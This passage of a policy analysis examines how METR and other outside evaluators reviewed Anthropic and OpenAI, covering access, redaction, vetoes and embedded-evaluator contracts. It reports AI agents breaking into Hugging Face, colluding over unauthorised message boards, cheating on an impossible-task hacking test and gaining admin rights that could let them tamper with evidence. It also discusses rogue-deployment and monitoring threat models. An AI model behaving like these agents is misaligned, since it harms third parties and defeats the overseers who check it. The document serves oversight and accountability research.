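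Even 15 clear answers would have provided little information, because the result would be the same whether all 15 people put the chance at 1% or at 45%. At 45%, Anthropic's own staff would think the model almost as likely as not to match a junior colleague. METR graded this as a significant issue and suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

METR also objected to how Anthropic ran the survey. The survey's title included ASL-4, a tier of stricter precautions in Anthropic's safety policy, and Anthropic told respondents in the first line that their answers would help rule that tier in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more danger, so anyone who had misread the question and understated the model's ability was never asked to reconsider. METR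 called these issues minor. It had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It did rate one concern as significant, that employees may not judge accurately how AI affects their own work. It based this concern on its earlier randomised trials with software developers.

METR's other significant issues were about the structure of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields without explicitly arguing for it. It also ruled out only full automation, but METR wrote that progress could still accelerate dangerously if models ran all the experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

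### Why METR published an original and an updated review

The original review describes the risk report as METR received it. The updated review describes the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it, and drops two objections. One was the significant issue about the missing answer, which METR expected Anthropic to acknowledge in the text. The other was a minor issue that the risk report slightly overstated the survey's result by leaving out the word "modest" when it described the improvements to the model's tools. Four significant and three minor issues remain.

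Both removed objections were about how Anthropic had described the survey, so rewording could fix them. No edit to the report could fix the survey's lack of an answer below 50%. Readers can see this difference because both documents were published, whereas the 2025 footnote, which gave totals, did not show it. METR (2026) recommended the original to readers in the post introducing the two documents, and promised another update if the published revision changed its opinion.

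Publishing only the updated review would have hidden Anthropic's miscount and made the report look better than it was when Anthropic first relied on it. Publishing only the original would have left METR criticising sentences that Anthropic was about to correct. Comparing the two versions shows only what changed after April 27. Neither includes objections that METR dropped between its first list in March and the finished review.

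### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting the argument for it

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. METR also had evidence from its own tests of the model and from months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a scientific field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had needed to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone.

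METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but marked its agreement as "uncertain" on the claim that this was enough to consider the risk low. It still graded no issue as critical, because that grade is for flaws that would change the key conclusion, so a reader who counted only critical issues would have missed the main criticism. METR said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if the answers had not satisfied it.

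The outside evidence also came too late to justify the original decision, since months of uneventful use can show that releasing Opus 4.6 was safe, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. METR's March review has the same weakness, because METR said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. This way of reaching agreement works only if the model turns out to be harmless, and it does not help with models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders have no experience of them.

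### The veto that Anthropic did not use

For the February report, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review or block the review entirely, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR said the veto existed because the process was still a pilot, and that it wanted to limit such rights to redaction in future. Anthropic redacted nothing and did not block publication.

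The veto would have been awkward to use. Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review appeared. The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss would have a similar effect.

The published review is also some evidence that Anthropic's veto did not soften METR's criticism. METR wrote that a central argument was inadequate and that a published sentence was inaccurate, and Anthropic let the review through. But METR still agreed that the risk was very low. The record doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if METR had judged the risk to be high, or whether the veto would have changed how METR worded that review.

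### What the withheld evidence changed in October 2026

Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026), the report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument weakens as models become more capable. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards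 and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this, but they could not judge how much weaker the monitoring was. In 2025, by contrast, METR had found that the redactions hid little of importance to its conclusions.

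Anthropic again had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it, because the two sides had agreed on the work before the company announced new terms for outside evaluators. It made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues said they made minor changes to wording, clarity and methodology after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions. The changes to methodology suggest that the feedback also corrected something in METR's work, as factual review is meant to do.

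### The dispute over the warning threshold

Two METR documents followed on November 5. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It also judged that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

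This disagreement is more awkward than the one about the survey. METR and Anthropic agreed about the danger in July but disagreed about whether a warning should already have been triggered. The word "plausible" is cautious and leaves open the possibility that Anthropic was right. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was more direct about the situation in the autumn. She wrote that, on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She did not present this as METR's official verdict.

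By November, the July models under review were no longer Anthropic's most advanced. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the company had completed training runs for two more internal models since July, Model 3 and Model 4.

### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the second document that day, was an attempt to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. METR staff carried it out between August 12 and October 29. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews that by agreement did not cover the most sensitive topics. In a few cases it refused to provide information it considered too sensitive.

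Part of the estimate comes from benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 this number had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

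METR had some of the same trouble with the staff surveys that it had identified in May. The Indian Express reported that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called such answers hard to interpret and treated them as consistent with a doubled pace, but not as a measurement of it.

METR said its estimate of the acceleration might be too high if progress between 2023 and 2025 had been unusually slow, or if other changes at the company accounted for more of the speedup. It also said the estimate might be too low if the most recent growth rates were still rising.

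### What the redactions removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, along with a table of the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But the redactions stopped it from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration and removed much of its analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of computing power or data. METR reported that it had seen no sign of a bottleneck that would halt the acceleration within 12 months, but readers couldn't see most of its reasons. METR also acknowledged that it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as new information arrived.

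METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. Readers therefore depend on the redaction statement much more than they did in 2025, when the redactions were small. They can learn from such a statement that important evidence is missing, but they cannot assess that evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, inferred in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the hidden evidence makes METR's case stronger. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI systems improving their own successors.) He took METR to be implying that the public argument was only the part it was allowed to present. METR's own account is more mixed. It said that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, that its staff disagreed among themselves, and that researchers at both organisations were very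 unsure how to fit the pieces together. Publishing the evidence would have let other researchers try to narrow the range from 1.3 to 3, though they might not have succeeded.

Anthropic did not contest the main findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had reached them completely independently. His full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was warning about. Anthropic thought it had made the right trade-off and was still reviewing it. He also promised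 that Anthropic would produce its own report, including where the company stood against its safety policy.

The safety argument for secrecy has some force here, because the finding is that better methods bring danger sooner. But the same redaction also protects Anthropic from competitors, and an outsider cannot separate the two motives. In 2025 METR had judged whether each cut in Anthropic's report was justified on balance. In November METR described what its readers had lost through the cuts, and the company explained why it had made them.

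Other people could in principle look at the full evidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In November he urged Congress to subpoena the unredacted assessment.

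## Negotiating access and publication: METR's four-company pilot and the embedded evaluators

While METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, it ran a pilot in which four competing companies agreed to undergo the same examination at the same time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than a particular model before release. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that between February 16 and March 16, 2026, the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring.

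METR also described the terms it had accepted, and wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### What the four companies agreed to

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, the pace of progress, and how its staff used and monitored AI. The work then went through four steps:

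1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. It could redact the others or have METR present them anonymously.
3. METR wrote a single public report, which the companies had no right to approve.
4. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

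METR controlled its conclusions but not the companies' facts, an arrangement it called a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts that had required it to submit certain reports for approval. Earlier standards for publishing outside testers' findings were low. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reported these findings in its own system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, "where possible and relevant".

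The private reports let the companies check METR's factual claims before anyone else read them, so a company could object if it thought METR had misunderstood its monitoring. But a company that withholds a fact weakens any public conclusion that depends on it. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This assurance is limited, because METR noted a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. It acknowledged that the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims, and that the report did not mark these cuts.

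### What silent exit hides

At any point before approving the disclosure of facts about itself, a company could leave the pilot without the public finding out. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could learn what METR had concluded about it and then decide whether to stay.

Suppose ten companies join such a pilot and three of them have a serious problem. Two of the three read their private reports and leave. The public report then shows a serious problem at one company in eight instead of three in ten. Every sentence in the report can still be true, including the redaction statement, because the evidence left with the companies and nobody had to redact it. Readers can't adjust for the gap because they don't know that anyone left, and the evaluator has promised not to tell them.

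The distortion makes the industry look safer only if companies with bad results are more likely to leave than others. That seems likely, though a company might also leave because its lawyers object or its staff have no time. There is no public evidence that any company left METR's pilot, but these terms would have kept a departure from becoming public.

The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss is less damaging, because the public still learns that an audit took place. A pilot covering several companies could at least publish how many of them started. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which one had left.

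The argument for silent exit is that competitors had not gone through a joint examination like this before, and a company that fears being unable to withdraw may refuse to start. Nobody knows whether all four would have joined without it. The option also affects the companies that stay, because until a company has approved its facts, the evaluator risks losing that company's whole contribution over one disputed sentence.

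### How good relations shaped METR's judgement

METR wrote that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies influenced the pilot. This reliance was one reason METR offered silent exit. It also led METR to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and to try to avoid inviting conspicuous comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

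Leaving out weak, marginal claims is ordinary editing and reduces false positives. But METR describes doing this for unflattering claims, so equally weak flattering claims may have stayed in. The high bar for contesting redactions matters more because it determined how much of the evidence readers saw.

Avoiding comparisons also removes most of the rivalry that may have pushed the companies named in Gender Shades to improve. But a ranking would be unfair if one company had shared more about its failures than another.

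METR stood by its conclusions despite all this. Its candour is to its credit, and is also the best available evidence on what influences evaluators, which outsiders can usually only speculate about. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so the influence came from the prospect of future access. One reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

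### The promises of September 2026 and the White House accord

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident alarmed the industry, and on September 12 Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside AI companies. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

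The first evaluator that Anthropic named was a consultancy, Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, September 18, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a business interest in staying on good terms.

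The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in late September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Reuters reported that President Trump called it "morally binding", which means a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but not a lawsuit.

The signatories describe their commitment differently. Anthropic says companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, while OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description specifies who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see, or whether the public can read the results. Under either description, a company could apparently comply by hiring a reviewer it likes to answer a narrow question in private. A company and its evaluator could also disagree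 about a finding indefinitely without breaking the accord.

### What evaluators and OpenAI proposed

The accord left the details to contracts, and both sides had already begun publishing what they thought the contracts should contain. METR's July 28 proposal for investigations after an incident covered the questions to answer, the access needed and how to share the findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI followed on September 22 with four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for how they should work. The same month, the AI Evaluator Forum issued its open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In October METR published further proposals, on assessing unreleased models.

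| Proposal | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, July | Transcripts of the incident, interviews with employees, and the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour | Findings, shared in ways the proposal sets out |
| OpenAI, September | Whatever the two sides agree on before testing | The assessor's own findings, after the company has had time to fix problems and protect sensitive information |
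| Open letter, September | Broad access to the company | Findings under the evaluator's independent control, with protection from retaliation |
| METR, October | Private interviews with staff, and ideally the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions | Timely assessments that are open about access limits and redactions |

All of these proposals would let evaluators reach their own conclusions, but they differ on what happens when an evaluator wants to examine something outside the plan. OpenAI wants both sides to agree on scope and access before testing, which protects a company from an evaluator who keeps widening the search until they find something. METR's July proposal starts from a known incident, so investigators already know which behaviour to explain. An assessment of an unreleased model has no such starting point, and its most important finding may be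 in records that nobody thought to include. Employee-like access therefore suits it much better than an agreed list of documents.

Timing is another point of disagreement. Computer-security researchers often give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it, because criminals could use the details. OpenAI's principle makes sense for a finding like that, such as a way past a model's safeguards. It makes less sense when the finding is that a company's monitoring misses a type of misbehaviour and the company keeps using the model, because the delay then keeps the public from learning about a current risk. METR, by contrast, has asked for timely publication. An agreement could set a fixed number of days and give the company longer only for details that would help an attacker.

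Only the evaluators' letter asks for protection from retaliation, and METR's account of the pilot suggests this is hard to provide. A contract can stop a company from cutting off access halfway through an audit, but it can't easily make the company sign the next contract. Bak-Coleman raises this objection to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's fuller standard, and METR's high bar for contesting redactions supports it. The open letter addresses a related problem by arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would seem to fail.

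### The argument over publication in October

Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, despite what they had said in September. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by October 8.

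Anthropic replied that this did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said it had told previous evaluators that they would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

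Neither reply directly contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and its objection to the word "all" doesn't rule out others. OpenAI denied only that it sought approval rights over the full text of reports, so it is unclear how much control it wanted over particular passages. Reuters had also seen a contract between an AI company and an evaluator that could stop the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a term can work as a veto, as can the clauses in OpenAI's 2025 agreements.

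The anonymous sources may have been parties to the negotiation, with an interest in making the companies look controlling. But the timing suggests the outcome was still open when the story came out. Three days after October 5, one company had apparently changed its position, and within another week it announced terms that gave up the veto.

### What developers fear from embedded evaluators

The developers' fear of leaks to rivals is more reasonable for embedded evaluators than for visiting ones. An evaluator who spends two days testing a finished model learns fairly little about how the company made it. One who spends months in the office talking to researchers could learn which methods work and which have failed, and could remember this without copying a file. Companies in other industries also commonly stop contractors from sharing such information. The AI developers are competing for investors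 ahead of possible stock-market listings, and trade secrets could account for much of their value.

The same few evaluators also work for several companies. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a researcher could in principle move from one company's office to the other's. One safeguard under discussion in October was a rule against working inside two companies at the same time. The rule would mainly reduce the evaluators' flexibility if it applied to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose one developer and no evaluator could compare the two.

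Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that binding agreements cover the embedded team, and that METR staff outside it have no access to its work, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects. METR already had a confidentiality policy, dated February 2026, which sorts information into six levels. Staff refer to an unreleased model only by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. According to METR, new staff practise keeping secrets under mock questioning, and the organisation keeps a log of slips and near misses.

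These precautions reduce the risk but can't remove it. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case, but a company deciding whether to share its training methods could reasonably count the incidents against METR.

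The other safeguard that Reuters reported, having company staff watch the evaluators work, would make interviews less useful. An employee who wants to say that the safety team gets ignored is unlikely to do so in front of a colleague. This safeguard therefore conflicts with METR's October proposal for private interviews. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, explained why evaluators want such interviews, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots."

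METR's confidentiality rules also create a small problem for its own proposals. The policy warns staff that confirming METR does *not* have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. That is sensible advice for conference conversations, but a published audit has to state what the auditor did not see, or readers will assume it saw everything. An audit contract should therefore explicitly allow the evaluator to disclose the limits of its access.

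Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The developers' case for secrecy is strongest for information that has nothing to do with safety, such as customer data. It is weaker when a fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk, as with the causes of Anthropic's faster research. A company that decides alone whether to disclose such a fact will usually have a respectable reason to keep it secret.

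### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access, and explained that it was developing three tiers for outside evaluators. Reuters described the tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrowly scoped investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
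- Evaluators in the third tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier, while SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the first. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and was now examining the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

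The tiers let Anthropic build trust in an evaluator before giving it sensitive material. But first-tier evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish, a restriction that Anthropic itself thinks should eventually end. Its announcement lists the freedom to publish observations among four things evaluators need. A first-tier evaluator has an incentive to please Anthropic, which decides both whether its report is published and whether it moves up a tier. The risk is greatest when a first review finds something alarming. Publishing the criteria for moving between tiers would help, as would always letting first-tier evaluators disclose that they did a review and whether Anthropic approved publication.

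Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when they matter enough.

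METR has read the passages Anthropic redacts, so it can judge how much they mattered, but it can't do this for the architecture, which it never sees. If an unusual design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR would have to notice the effect in the model's behaviour or hear about it from someone with permission to tell. METR can still report that it lacked this access, and it said in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report would openly describe its scope, access and other limitations.

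Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR, can choose somebody else next time, and has no legal duty to have an embedded evaluator.

### Challenging a redaction without revealing it

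METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

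Agreeing on the categories beforehand makes it harder for a company to come up with a new ground for secrecy after reading an embarrassing finding. METR's ability to challenge redactions publicly then gives the company a reason to apply the categories honestly. In a hypothetical case, METR writes that Anthropic's monitoring failed for nine days and explains why, and Anthropic removes the explanation as commercially sensitive. METR can publish that the monitoring failed, that Anthropic cut the explanation, and that in METR's view most of the cut text did not fit the agreed category, so journalists and regulators would know what to ask about.

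Readers still couldn't tell who was right. METR might have misunderstood which details would help a competitor, and Anthropic could not rebut METR in public without disclosing the passage it wanted to protect. The published arrangement has no third party to read the passage and decide. The challenge gives a company more reason to avoid an unjustified redaction but does not reverse one.

METR may also hesitate to use this right. In the pilot, it chose to contest few redactions to protect its relations with the companies, and an evaluator working in a company's office may be even more reluctant to accuse that company of misusing its redaction rights. If METR's reports contain no challenges, readers won't know whether the redactions were fair or METR decided they weren't worth a dispute. METR could reduce this ambiguity by stating its view of every category of redaction in every report, as it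 did with its four questions in 2025, so that readers would notice an omission.

No report from the embedded evaluators has tested these terms yet. The heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed came out three weeks after the announcement, but in a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

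OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its agreement with Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms. Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

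| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague on alignment risk | Employees selected by OpenAI, with Apollo able to suggest candidates |
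| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |
| Public comment on redactions | Whether METR thinks they were justified | How they affect Apollo's conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

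OpenAI accepted that it could not withhold or redact material merely because it was unfavourable. However, intellectual property remains a broad ground for doing so, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that limits on published evidence could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

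According to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish something it learned in a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in June. The engineer may be misremembering or may mean a different system, so publishing the remark unchecked could produce a false positive. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to it or look for the gap in the records. But if June falls outside the agreed period, Apollo has no right to the records and can only ask for the attestation. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn that Apollo asked for an attestation and did not get it, but not what the engineer said. The rule therefore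 protects the company against rumours, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of a report when nobody else can confirm it.

If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. That would discourage the employees with the most reason to speak up, including anyone who saw OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to more people, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

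Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Von Arx noted that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had picked good partners, but wrote that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's agreement with METR does cover company practices.

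The other three agreements vary widely. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some of what it learns. This is closer to technical consulting than to an audit. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public has no other source of information about. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

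METR's agreement is narrower but gives it more freedom. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. The two sides had also preliminarily agreed that METR would assess the systems OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour, but they were still negotiating the scope of that assessment when OpenAI announced it.

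## OpenAI's two outside reviews of 2026: scope, redaction and staff contact

OpenAI allowed two outside reviews before it signed the November agreements. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and separately tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The disputes were about what the reviewers could examine and publish and, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, which employees could talk to reviewers without risking their jobs.

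### The seven questions and the dates

The agents behind the July break-in had contacted one another during a hacking test and worked together to cheat on it. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, describes the terms of the investigation and its findings.

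The plan contained seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed a day earlier for any investigation of this kind. They included which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The plan left out three of METR's proposed questions: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

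Because the review covered the seventh question but not training, readers learn how the test contributed to the agents' behavior but almost nothing about how training did. The investigators could report that many of the test's tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this.

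OpenAI also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary on Redwood's site, gives it as July 7 to 13, but the difference hardly matters because virtually all the data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day, and both the transcripts and Hugging Face's account support this. The scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

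The end date also made evidence from within the review period less reliable. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on July 20, but OpenAI reported that agents had gained administrator rights over the system holding the board by July 19, so they could have altered or deleted earlier messages. METR thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, partly because it had no transcripts from those last days. A plan that limits findings to certain dates should still let the auditor check for tampering up to the day the developer collects the evidence.

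### How two days became six

OpenAI first offered two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts recording what individual agents did and thought. It had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so they cannot show how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of the attack.

In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had built the dataset, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time from a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

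They also tested whether the data was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it because some had gaps. The messages and transcripts are separate records, so if a developer held back some transcripts, the auditor would find messages that matched none of the transcripts provided.

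The extra visits corrected at least one mistake. The investigators had thought a recurring word on the board was the name of a project phase, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Other mistakes may remain, because there was so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Among other errors, the model overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They found no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it.

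METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, so the company supplied both the evidence and the main tool for analyzing it. No rule required OpenAI to provide more of either. It did so after two drafts described what was missing, which suggests that an auditor's right to report the limits of its access can help it get more access.

### Redactions, and edits that were not redactions

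OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers what kind of material was missing. According to the opening redaction statement, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

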